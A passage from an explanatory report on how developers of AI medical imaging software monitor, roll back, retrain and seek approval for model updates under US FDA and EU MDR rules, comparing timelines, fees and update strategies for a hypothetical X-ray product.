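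These estimates assume that the correct diagnosis is known soon after the AI gives its result. For the invented product it usually is, because radiologists read every X-ray. For other products it takes much longer. Feng and colleagues give the example of GRAIL's blood test for early cancer. The company's study checked whether doctors diagnosed cancer within 30 months. If GRAIL updated such a test every six months, it could release five more versions by the time it had full results for the first.

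The delay also varies by type of error. Doctors discover a false alarm as soon as they investigate it, but they may not discover a missed case until the patient gets worse. Early figures can therefore make a new version look safer than it is. Treatment can also distort the figures, as in the intensive care examples of Balcarcel and colleagues.

Developers can monitor some signals without waiting for a diagnosis, such as the share of X-rays that the software flags, which is available every day. In London, Kelly and colleagues learned from this share within about two weeks that their threshold was wrong. The share alone can't establish whether the software is accurate, because it can change when a hospital treats sicker patients and stay the same when the software flags the wrong patients.

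For software that gives a probability, *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) recommends tracking calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens to patients. In the paper's simulated year of use, a model's AUC stayed at about 0.83 while its average calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and the average harm in the worst 5% of prediction failures rose from 0.08 to 0.28. Calibration error and harm both passed their safety limits by the sixth month. The example was constructed, with limits chosen for the purpose, but the London sites had a similar problem in practice, with too many recalls despite an unchanged AUC.

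### Withdrawing a version

The developer should decide before release what would make it restore the previous version, because during an incident there will be commercial pressure to wait for more data. The FDA leaves the rollback criteria to the manufacturer. The developer of the invented software could start with hypothetical limits like these.

| Signal | How soon it appears | Response |
|---|---|---|
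| The share of flagged X-rays doubles or halves at one hospital | Days | Check the X-ray machine, the routing of images and the threshold first |
| The same shift occurs at many hospitals just after an update | Days | Restore the previous version, then investigate |
| Pooled sensitivity falls below 88% by more than chance would explain | Weeks or months | Run both versions on the same recent X-rays and restore the old one if it does better |
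| A patient comes to serious harm after a missed flag | Depends on the hospital's report | Report the incident, run the X-ray through both versions and look for similar cases |

A rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. When an image-routing fault stopped an algorithm at the Mayo Clinic, restoring an older version would not have helped. If the patient population has changed, the old version may perform worse than the new one. In that case the developer might have to adjust the threshold or tell hospitals to stop relying on the flags until it has retrained the model.

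An older version can also lack something that hospitals now need. If the developer had added support for the third make of X-ray machine in the faulty update, a rollback would leave hospitals with that machine without working software. Releasing the retrained model separately from support for the new machine would avoid this, but would require an extra round of testing. The developer could also limit the damage by releasing each version to a few hospitals first, or by running it in the background for some weeks while radiologists continue to see the old version's flags. Both approaches delay useful updates.

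Withdrawing a version also has legal consequences. In the United States, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days. In the EU, the manufacturer must inform the authorities before taking corrective action, unless the matter is urgent, and must send users a safety notice. An EU manufacturer should also ask its notified body in advance whether the certificate still covers the older version after an update. Otherwise it might need approval for a rollback that patients need urgently.

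Periodic retraining gives the manufacturer a tested version to go back to. With continuous learning, the manufacturer would have to save copies of the model as it changed and work out which was the last good one. If each of 40 hospitals had its own learning copy, the manufacturer would have to do this separately for each, with only ten confirmed cases a month from each hospital to judge by.

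## What approval takes and where developers launch first

Small companies often can't afford to seek approval in the United States and the EU at the same time, so they have to choose which market to enter first. Developers consider how long the first approval takes, what it costs and how much the product can earn, as well as the rules on updates. If the common claim about the two systems were right, those rules would give developers who plan to update their models a reason to launch first in the United States.

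### Times and fees in the United States

According to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026), decisions on 510(k) applications from fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) took an average of 141 days. In the radiology office, which would probably handle the invented collapsed-lung software, the average was 150 days. FDA staff had the application for 78 of those days, and the company had it for the other 72, usually to answer questions. A fifth of the radiology decisions came within 86 days, and another fifth took 231 days or more. The office cleared 456 devices and rejected five.

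De Novo requests are slower and riskier for developers. Those from fiscal year 2025 have taken an average of 278 days so far. By the end of June 2026, the FDA had granted 28 and declined seven, and another 15 had been withdrawn by the company or deleted by the agency. Twelve were still pending, so the final average will probably be higher.

Reviews seem to be getting slower. The average 510(k) review took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, about a week longer than a year earlier, according to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG reported in MedTech Dive (2026). The FDA cut more than 3,000 jobs in 2025 and is now trying to hire more than 2,000 people. Under a draft agreement, the agency's target for 510(k) decisions would fall from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, according to MedTech Dive.

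The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the fees for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A 510(k) costs $28,653 and a De Novo request $191,020. Qualifying small businesses pay a quarter of these amounts. They make up 51% of 510(k) applicants and 81% of De Novo applicants, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Most manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year to register, with no automatic discount for small businesses. Launching the invented software through a 510(k) would cost $42,438 in FDA fees, including registration, or $20,948 for a small business.

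### Times and fees in the European Union

The best figures on how long European certification takes come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey funded by the European Commission. All 53 notified bodies designated under the MDR or IVDR supplied data up to February 2026. Most software in classes IIa and IIb needs a quality-system certificate. Of the notified bodies that had issued one under the MDR, 62% reported taking 13 to 18 months for a new certificate, and 30% reported 6 to 12 months. Certification that also covers an individual product, as class III devices require, takes longer. About half of the notified bodies reported taking 13 to 18 months for it, and another 31% reported 19 to 24 months.

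These times start when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract. In 65% of cases, they signed within two months of the application, but in 18% it took more than three months. The percentages for certification times count notified bodies rather than certificates, so a small organisation counts as much as a large one. The notified bodies also reported their own times, which may make them look faster than they are.

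A radiology 510(k) takes about five months on average, while a typical European certificate takes more than a year. The European certificate also covers the manufacturer's quality system, which the FDA does not certify before a 510(k) decision, so the comparison is not quite fair. A company that already holds a certificate for similar software might add a product faster. But for a new company, the difference is large enough to affect when it starts earning money.

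The EU has no equivalent of the FDA's fee table. Each notified body sets its own rates and must publish a list of its standard fees, but the total depends on how many hours its staff spend on the file. The Austrian survey measured time, not prices. A developer should therefore ask several notified bodies for quotes that cover the first certificate, the annual audits and later changes.

### The time and cost of a later change

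If the developer of the invented software retrained it twice a year for five years, it would produce ten new versions. Under an authorised change plan, these would need no new applications or application fees. Without a plan, ten 510(k)s would cost $286,530 at current rates, or $71,630 for a small business. The shorter Special 510(k) costs the same as the traditional kind. The fee has just risen by 10% in one year, so the real total would probably be higher.

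Time could be a bigger problem than money. If each version took the average 150 days, hospitals would receive it only about a month before the next one was ready for review. Special 510(k)s were much faster in the quarter Innolitics examined, but the developer can't be sure every retrained version would qualify. González and colleagues warn that small start-ups may postpone updates because they struggle to pay for re-approval.

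There is less information about changes in Europe. By February 2026, notified bodies had received 9,724 applications for changes to MDR certificates, about 30% of all MDR applications, according to a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute. The count covers devices of every kind and does not show how many changes involved retraining. The survey also did not measure how long notified bodies took to approve the changes.

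| | United States | European Union, class IIa or IIb |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first approval | About 150 days for a radiology 510(k), 278 for a De Novo request | Usually 13 to 18 months after signing the contract |
| Fee for first approval | $28,653 for a 510(k), $191,020 for a De Novo request; a quarter of that for small businesses | Set by each notified body |
| Change within an authorised plan | No application and no application fee | No binding equivalent yet; depends on the notified body |
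| Other change that needs approval | $28,653 for a new 510(k); median 29 days for a Special 510(k) and 170.5 for a traditional one in one quarter of 2026 | The notified body's rates; from February 2027, up to 30 days for its first review |

The fees don't include the cost of collecting and labelling X-rays for each version, which in either market could easily exceed the FDA's fee.

### Which market came first from 2015 to 2020

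A few years ago, developers more often entered Europe first. Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021), in *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, compared AI devices that reached the US and European markets between January 2015 and March 2020. They searched FDA databases, public registers in several European countries, news articles and company websites, and checked the results by hand. They found 222 devices in the United States and 240 in Europe, which in their study included the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Turkey.

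Of these, 124 devices were on both markets. Eighty reached Europe first and 44 reached the United States first. Among the 116 that used the 510(k) route, the European CE mark came a median of 137 days earlier than US clearance. After the researchers adjusted for company size, medical specialty and other factors, the gap was 166 days.

Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that devices may have been approved first in Europe because evaluation there was less rigorous, but they say this needs more analysis. They cite an FDA report on 12 devices that were approved only in Europe and later proved unsafe or ineffective. The report is weak evidence about AI because the FDA chose the cases and was defending its own stricter system.

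At least 85 of the study's 240 European devices, or 35%, were in class I, where the manufacturer could apply the CE mark without a notified body. This may help explain why some devices reached Europe first, but the study does not show how many of those 80 devices were in class I, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The MDR replaced the earlier rules in May 2021, and its Rule 11 leaves very little software in class I. A new product of this kind now needs a certification that often takes more than a year.

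The European count is also probably too low, because there was no complete public register and the researchers excluded devices whose CE date they could not establish. Their results describe a period before the MDR, the AI Act and almost all of the FDA's change plans, so they are a poor guide to what developers do now.

### Newer evidence on where companies launch

The more recent evidence comes mainly from surveys of the whole device industry rather than from approval dates for AI products. MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) states that one in three manufacturers now gives the EU lower priority for first approvals. About 60% name the administrative burden and cost of approval as the main barrier to bringing innovative devices to the EU.

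MedTech Europe published these figures in a paper arguing for lighter rules, and its member companies have an incentive to emphasise their difficulties. "Deprioritising" the EU could mean anything from launching there a few months later to not launching there at all. But the result is consistent with the official review times, which would now give many developers a reason to start in the United States.

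The European Commission reached a similar but more cautious view when it evaluated the MDR and IVDR. It found that the rules had made devices safer but often at disproportionate cost, and that manufacturers could not predict how long certification would take. It warned that companies, especially small ones, may therefore delay launches or stop supplying products. The Commission was making the case for its own reform, which it expects to save about €3.3 billion a year, according to MedTech Dive.

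A study by the consultancy EY, also for the Commission, found that more than half of device companies in the EU had reduced their product ranges to cope with the rules (reported in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, 2026). The cuts show pressure on manufacturers, but companies that dropped old products did not necessarily launch new ones elsewhere.

### The shortage of notified bodies

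A lack of notified bodies, which critics of the European system often blame, is a less convincing explanation now than it was in July 2023. At that time, only seven of the 35 notified bodies tracked by the consultancy OpenRegulatory offered an audit within a year, according to González and colleagues. There are now 52 notified bodies designated under the MDR. In the Austrian survey, insufficient resources accounted for only 30 of the 524 reasons that notified bodies gave for refusing applications. Far more often, the reason was that the application was incomplete or outside the notified body's area of competence.

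The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, counted 25,978 MDR applications and 13,953 certificates by the end of 2025. Manufacturers withdrew some applications, notified bodies refused others, and one application can lead to several certificates, so the difference between the totals is not the number of applications still pending. Team-NB's members received about 5,000 applications in 2025, down from 6,400 in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to a May 2024 deadline for makers of many older devices to apply if they wanted to keep selling them.

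The number of notified bodies has grown, but certification is not yet clearly faster. In a Commission survey from mid-2025, 36% of notified bodies issued quality-system certificates within 6 to 12 months, compared with 30% in the latest survey. Much of the delay is outside their control. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), a summary by a Portuguese technology institute, reports that manufacturers account for 58% of the time on average. If certification took 15 months and the notified body halved the time it took, the total would still be about 12 months, more than twice the average for a radiology 510(k).

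Staff shortages can slow notified bodies' work even when they don't lead to refusals. But incomplete applications probably matter at least as much, since only 14 of the 52 notified bodies considered more than half of the applications they received complete.

### Other reasons to start in the United States

Market size attracts developers, but it can't by itself explain the recent change in where they launch first. The United States was already an attractive market between 2015 and 2020, when most devices sold in both places reached Europe first. Market size may have mattered more once Europe lost its advantage in speed. The European market is also large, at about €170 billion for medical technology in 2024 according to an estimate cited by the European Commission, and MedTech Europe ranks the EU second in the world. A CE mark allows sales throughout the EU, but each country decides separately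 what its health system will pay for.

The five-year limit on certificates is a less likely reason to delay a first launch, because the manufacturer pays for renewal only later. It better explains why companies drop older products, though it could still make a new product with low expected sales not worth certifying.

The AI Act can't have directly delayed many devices, because its high-risk duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028. But it may affect developers' current decisions. If the developer of the invented software applied to a notified body in January 2027 and signed a contract in March, it could expect a certificate between April and September 2028. With a delay of a few months, it could also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. It would be reasonable for the developer to launch in the United States while waiting for the EU to settle its reform.

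### Whether the rules on updates matter

The rules on updates have probably affected where only a minority of developers launch first so far. Dabek and colleagues found change plans for only 5.4% of recently authorised AI devices, and many more companies would be asking for them if they were a main reason to enter the United States first. Wu and colleagues found that few manufacturers had reported retraining their models. A developer that expects to leave its model unchanged for several years gains little from a plan, but can still save months by starting with the FDA.

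Even though plans are little used, update rules might still lead a company to launch first in the United States, because quick Special 510(k)s also make updates easier there. The difference in update rules could decide the choice for a product like the invented software, which has two new versions a year.

The available data can't separate these causes. MedTech Europe's survey answers combine all regulatory costs, and the review times show which route is faster but not why a company chose it. A better test would follow AI devices launched since 2021, recording their U.S. and European approval dates, their European risk class and how often the manufacturer retrains the model. If manufacturers of frequently retrained models launched first in the United States much more often than manufacturers of similar locked products, update rules would be a likely cause. The EU's device database, Eudamed,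 could eventually supply some of the European dates.

The EU's reform may not provide a clear test either, because it would change the rules on updates, certificates, risk classes and AI in one law. If developers then return to launching in Europe first, it will be hard to tell which change was the reason.

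## Choosing an update strategy for two markets

Once a product is on sale in both markets, its developer has to decide which hospitals get a retrained version and when. Under an FDA change plan, American hospitals can get it as soon as it passes its tests, while European hospitals may have to wait for a notified body to review it. The developer can keep one locked model everywhere, update more often in the United States than in the EU, or hold every release until both markets can have it. The developer can also offer the FDA plan to its notified body, or limit changes to settings such as the threshold.

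### One locked model in both markets

A locked model that the developer never retrains is the cheapest to maintain. It needs no release tests or submissions, and every complaint and published study concerns the same version. Wu and colleagues found few retrained devices, so most developers seem to have ended up with this strategy, deliberately or not.

A developer that chooses a locked model still has to pay for monitoring, because drift can make the model less accurate. The strategy fails if accuracy drops and the developer has no replacement ready. Collecting and labelling enough X-rays from scratch could take many months, during which hospitals would have to keep using the less accurate model or switch it off. The developer should therefore keep collecting labelled X-rays in case it needs to retrain.

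### More frequent updates in the United States

With separate schedules, American hospitals get every new version immediately, while the EU version changes less often, perhaps once a year. The developer makes fewer submissions to its notified body. The developer also learns how a version performs in American hospitals before releasing it in Europe, and can drop one that performs badly.

This strategy requires the developer to support two versions at once. It fails if the European version falls so far behind that one submission has to cover several years of changes, or if a newer version fixes a safety problem that European patients are still exposed to.

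### One shared release schedule

A shared schedule gives every hospital the same version on the same day, once both approvals are in. This simplifies support and lets hospitals in both markets compare their results directly. But American hospitals wait months for a model that the FDA already allows the developer to release, and European hospitals don't get it any sooner.

The test results also get older during the wait. A version that passed on recent X-rays in March may not reach hospitals until October, and some hospitals may have new machines by then. The strategy fails if approval takes longer than the interval between retrainings, because each version is then out of date by the time it is released. Retraining once a year instead of twice would reduce this problem and halve the number of tests and submissions.

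### A two-year timeline for the invented product

Suppose hospitals in both markets start with version 1 of the invented collapsed-lung software. The developer finishes testing retrained versions 2 to 5 in months 3, 9, 15 and 21, and all four pass. Suppose also that the FDA has authorised the developer's change plan, but the notified body insists on approving every version. If the developer kept a separate update schedule for each market, it would submit only versions 3 and 5 in the EU.

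The European review time is based partly on legal limits. Under the European Commission regulation that applies from 25 February 2027, notified bodies have up to 30 days for the first review of a change, 90 days for any further assessment and 20 days to issue a supplement to the certificate, or 140 days in total. The notified body can also pause the assessment up to five times while the manufacturer answers questions. The timeline includes an assumed 72 days for these pauses, the average time for which companies held their applications during the FDA's radiology reviews, which brings approval to about seven months.

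| Month | Locked model, both markets | Separate schedules, US | Separate schedules, EU | Shared schedule, both markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| 6 | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| 12 | Version 1 | Version 3 | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| 18 | Version 1 | Version 4 | Version 3 | Version 3 |
| 24 | Version 1 | Version 5 | Version 3 | Version 4 |

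The next table shows the amount of work and the length of the delay. A hospital is "behind" if a version newer than the one it uses has already passed its tests. For the locked model, the delay starts when the developer could have had a retrained version ready.

| Over two years | Locked model | Separate schedules | Shared schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test campaigns | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Submissions to the notified body | 0 | 2 | 4 |
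| New applications to the FDA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Months on an older version, US | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Months on an older version, EU | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Average number of versions behind, US | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average number of versions behind, EU | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

If each market has the same number of hospitals, hospitals are on average 0.7 versions behind under separate schedules and 1.0 behind under the shared schedule. European hospitals are slightly more up to date under the shared schedule, but only because the developer submits all four versions. If it also submitted all four under separate schedules, European hospitals would be just as up to date and American hospitals would not have to wait. The only reason to hold back the American releases is therefore to have the same version everywhere.

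Submissions also take up staff time. MedTech Europe's *IVDR & MDR Survey Results 2024* (2024) reports that manufacturers' own staff accounted for 90% of first-year certification costs, and notified body fees for only 7%. Those figures are for first certificates, but if the costs of changes are divided similarly, most of the cost of two extra submissions would be the developer's staff time.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

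The choice between separate and shared schedules depends most on how long the European review takes. If it takes less than three months, a shared schedule keeps hospitals more up to date than separate schedules with one European submission a year. At three months, the two strategies are equal. If the notified body approved each version at its first review, the process could take about two months, and hospitals would then be 0.3 versions behind on average with a shared schedule and 0.4 with separate ones.

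Reviews could also take longer than seven months. Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, called the proposed time limits unrealistic in *Annex VII* (2025) and asked for 150 days to assess technical documentation and 25 days for the final decision. Slides by BSI (2026), a notified body, contain a milder proposal of 90 days for simple changes and 120 for complex ones. The Commission kept the 90-day limit but raised the number of permitted pauses from three to five. If reviews took as long as Team-NB wanted, with the same pauses, approval would take about nine months. Separate schedules would then have a larger advantage, leaving hospitals 0.75 versions behind instead of 1.25.

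In MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026), manufacturers welcomed the time limits on notified bodies' assessments, but notified bodies may not have enough reviewers to meet them. According to RAPS, notified bodies cut internal assessment staff by 8% and subcontractors by 21% in 2025, and a new employee needs 12 to 18 months of training. If a notified body misses a deadline, it has to continue its assessment, and the change isn't automatically approved.

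The limits may not apply to every change. They exclude procedures for which the parties signed an agreement before 25 February 2027, although they would probably cover a change submitted after that date under an older framework agreement. For software in class IIa or IIb, it is also unclear whether they cover retraining. However, the contract for such a device might let the developer release some versions without approval, which would bring the EU schedule close to the American one.

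The result depends just as much on having an authorised American plan. Without one, each version might need a 510(k), which takes about five months. American hospitals would then be 0.75 versions behind on average. Separate schedules would lose their advantage, because hospitals across both markets would average 1.04 versions behind, compared with 1.0 under a shared schedule. Four applications would cost $114,612 in fees at the full rate.

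All these counts are based on the assumption that newer versions are better, although the developer's tests only show that each one isn't much worse. If retraining brings no measurable gain, the locked model is the best choice because it needs the least work. The developer should therefore look at the results of its first one or two retrainings before committing to two a year.

### One change plan for both reviewers

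Using a single plan for both markets could remove the delay. The developer writes the plan for the FDA, adds it to the European technical documentation and asks its notified body to treat the changes it covers as already assessed. If the notified body agrees, the developer can release every version in both markets as soon as it passes testing, with four test campaigns and no submissions for individual versions.

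The notified body could accept the plan now, based on COCIR's argument about assessed limits, or from August 2028, under the AI Act's exemption. A Commission official said the AI Act inspired the change plans in the proposed MDR reform (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). A plan written with the Act in mind may therefore need little rewriting if the reform passes.

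Having both the FDA and a notified body review the same plan can cause problems. If the notified body asks for a stricter minimum sensitivity, the developer can apply it in both markets, because any version that meets it also meets the FDA's minimum. If the notified body asks for a different reference standard, such as CT scans instead of radiologists' judgement, using that standard in the American tests could put the change outside the plan the FDA authorised. The developer should therefore discuss a draft with both reviewers before applying to either. Dividing the plan into a common core and a separate annex for each market would also make later revisions easier.

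The strategy fails if the notified body refuses the plan or accepts it only for minor changes. But the developer loses little from a refusal, because it can use the same documents and tests to support ordinary submissions.

### Changing only thresholds and local settings

The narrowest strategy keeps the model's parameters fixed and lets the developer or hospital adjust a setting within a range that reviewers have already assessed. Letting each hospital set its own threshold is a mild form of what RAPS calls local change, because every copy of the model still gives the same X-ray the same score.

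The advantage is that the developer can correct a threshold within days without a new submission. Most of the work comes at the start, when the developer has to test the whole range on each supported machine. The developer also has to decide how a hospital will choose its setting. A hospital with ten confirmed collapsed lungs a month would have 60 cases after six months. If the software found 90% of them, its true sensitivity there could be from about 80% to 95%. The developer should therefore pool cases from hospitals with the same machine before setting a threshold.

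This strategy fails if the model no longer ranks patients well. According to RAPS, a hospital that changes its copy beyond the manufacturer's limits can legally become a manufacturer. To keep hospitals from doing this accidentally, the developer can make the software reject settings outside the assessed range.

A developer can combine these strategies. The developer of the invented software could write one plan for both reviewers and include an adjustable threshold in the original documentation. The developer would release each version in the United States when it was ready. If the notified body refused the plan, the developer could submit one version a year in the EU and use the threshold to correct smaller problems between submissions.

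### Supporting two versions at once

When a hospital complains that the software missed a collapsed lung, support staff have to find out which version the hospital was using, and should then run the X-ray through every version still in use. If version 4 finds the collapsed lung and version 3 misses it, the problem may be solved in the United States but remain in the European Union. If both miss it, the developer has to investigate in both markets.

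A developer that keeps separate American and European versions may still have to report safety problems from one market in the other. American rules can require a manufacturer to report an event that happened in Europe if it sells the same or a similar device in the United States, and two versions that differ only in their parameters would probably count as similar. Under the MDR, a manufacturer must report a corrective action taken outside the EU if it also sells the device in the EU, unless the reason for the action applies only to the other country. The developer therefore needs one team that sees incidents from both markets and a record of which faults the versions share.

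Small problems also take longer to detect with two versions. Confirming a two-point fall in sensitivity takes more than four months when 40 hospitals use the same version, and more than nine months when 20 use each. An American version would be replaced after six months, too soon to confirm the fall from its own results.

A known fault in the older version is more serious. Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists, but a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer with separate schedules should therefore submit safety fixes to its notified body immediately instead of waiting for the yearly update.

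Published evidence also becomes harder to use when the two markets have different versions. An American study of version 4 is of little use to a French hospital considering version 3, and by the time the study appears, American hospitals may be using version 6. The clinical evidence for the EU has to support the version on sale there. Naming the version in every study and sales document would at least let readers check whether a study tested the version they are being offered.

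Hospitals that compare results have a similar problem. If an American hospital reports a sensitivity of 92% and a German one 89%, the difference could come from the patients, the machines or the software version. The developer could help by publishing the version comparisons it already makes before each release.

### Retraining on European patient data

Every strategy that involves retraining needs recent X-rays, and European ones are harder to obtain. X-rays that can be linked to a patient are health data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which prohibits their use unless an exception applies. Replacing the patient's name with a code generally doesn't exempt an X-ray from this rule if the developer has reasonable means of identifying the patient.

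A hospital doesn't need GDPR consent to use an X-ray to treat the patient. The developer usually processes X-rays on the hospital's behalf, and it needs a separate legal basis to reuse them for its own product because training its next model is a different purpose.

One such basis is explicit consent, which patients can withdraw at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but the developer generally has to stop using that patient's X-ray, so even a fixed test set can shrink. Another is the exception for scientific research, which depends on safeguards in EU or national law. Member states can add their own conditions for health data, and they may disagree on whether routine retraining by a company is research. A developer may therefore need a separate legal assessment for each member state where it has customers.

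Monitoring is easier to justify because the MDR requires it. The GDPR also has an exception for ensuring the quality and safety of medical devices, where EU or national law provides for it. A developer might therefore be allowed to measure how much its model's performance has declined on European X-rays but not to use the same X-rays to fix the model.

A developer that uses the same model in both markets could lose both versions if it trained the model on unlawfully processed personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national data protection authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities could order a company to delete a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

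González and colleagues suggest "pseudo-rehearsal" for developers that have had to give up old images. This group of methods limits forgetting without storing patients' images. Developers can also train the model on a hospital's own computers, so that new images stay at the hospital that produced them. This reduces data transfer, but the training still needs a legal basis.

Access to health data should improve under the European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025. Its main rules on reuse are due to apply from March 2029. Developers will be able to apply to national bodies for permission to use records to train and test algorithms in medical devices. Patients will have a right to opt out. Developers will have to work in secure computing environments and may take out only non-personal data, so they would probably have to show that the trained model reveals nothing about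 individual patients. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed easing parts of the GDPR for AI development, but developers shouldn't rely on such changes until they apply.

For now, the developer of the hypothetical software could train mostly on American X-rays and save its European ones for testing. The US health privacy law HIPAA lets hospitals share properly de-identified records without patients' consent. But Wu and colleagues found that models often perform worse at hospitals that supplied no training images. If the software performed worse on the European X-rays, the developer would need to negotiate for European training data.

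### Manufacturers' own accounts

Companies rarely explain publicly why they chose their update schedules. The closest evidence comes from surveys, mostly by trade associations that want lighter rules. Manufacturers report the figures themselves, and the figures cover all kinds of devices.

MedTech Europe surveyed 138 medical device manufacturers in spring 2024. Among the large ones, 72% said that before the MDR applied they had preferred the EU for a first approval, but only 39% still did. The share preferring the United States rose from 14% to 44%. Among small and medium-sized companies, 58% still chose the EU first.

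The same survey covered improvements to devices already certified under the MDR. About 32% of large manufacturers and 25% of smaller ones said they were doing less of this work, while 14% and 11% said they were doing more. MedTech Europe interprets this difference as reluctance to change certified devices. That is a fair reading, but more than half of each group reported neither an increase nor a decrease. Most respondents already had an MDR certificate, so the survey provides little information about companies that never applied.

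*Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746)* (BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, 2025), a survey of 245 manufacturers, most of them German, is more pessimistic. In it, 40% said they no longer launched innovations in the EU because of the two regulations. More than half of these companies launched them elsewhere, most often in the United States. The survey doesn't separate new products from updates, so it can't show how many companies give American hospitals a newer version of a device than European hospitals.

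Changes seem to take up much of manufacturers' work with notified bodies. MedTech Europe's *Report on Administrative Burden under IVDR and MDR* (2025) lists the change notification process as one of the five main burdens after a device goes on sale. In a July 2026 survey report by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 152 manufacturers said that 779 of their 1,319 MDR applications, or 59%, were for changes. Notified bodies put the share at about 30%. The two groups may count applications differently, and the manufacturers' answers cover only about 4% of all applications.

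We can also learn from what individual companies did, even without knowing their reasons. Imvaria used its American plan to update Fibresolve, but DESKi's later application for HeartFocus shows that a company with a plan doesn't have to use it for every update.

### Signs of a poor strategy

Some warning signs appear before a strategy fails. Several of those below come from a February 2026 workshop on change plans held by the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator. At the workshop, developers, clinicians and other experts discussed three real AI products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports their views, which are not the regulator's policy. The other signs follow from the strategies above.

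- The plan is too broad for anyone to test. Workshop participants worried that a vague purpose, such as use in "all patients", makes it hard to tell when a change goes beyond what reviewers assessed.
- The plan includes changes that the developer can't monitor. Participants thought such changes should not be eligible. If hospitals never report confirmed diagnoses, for example, the developer can't know whether retraining has helped.
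- Nobody adds up the small changes. Participants strongly agreed that several minor updates can together alter a product's risks, although they were unsure when this should lead to a new assessment.
- The developer ignores changes outside the model. A new screen layout or a misplaced decimal point can affect how doctors use a result, even if the parameters stay the same.
- The model is locked and nobody watches it. A developer that can't say how many X-rays its software flagged last month, or on which machines, would probably learn about drift from a complaint.
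- The release schedule treats the legal maximum as a promise. If a two-month delay at the notified body would leave hospitals without support for a new machine, the schedule is too tight.
- The contract with the notified body doesn't specify which retrained versions need approval. The developer may then discover the answer only after it has trained and tested one.
- The European version has no end date. If the developer keeps postponing its next submission, separate schedules gradually turn into a locked model for Europe, without the savings of having only one version to support.

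The European Commission regulation will give developers better figures for checking their schedules. It requires notified bodies to publish yearly reports on how long their assessments take and what they cost, including assessments of changes, with the first reports due by 30 April 2028. If a notified body's report showed that changes typically took two months instead of seven, the developer of the hypothetical software would have good reason to reconsider a shared schedule.
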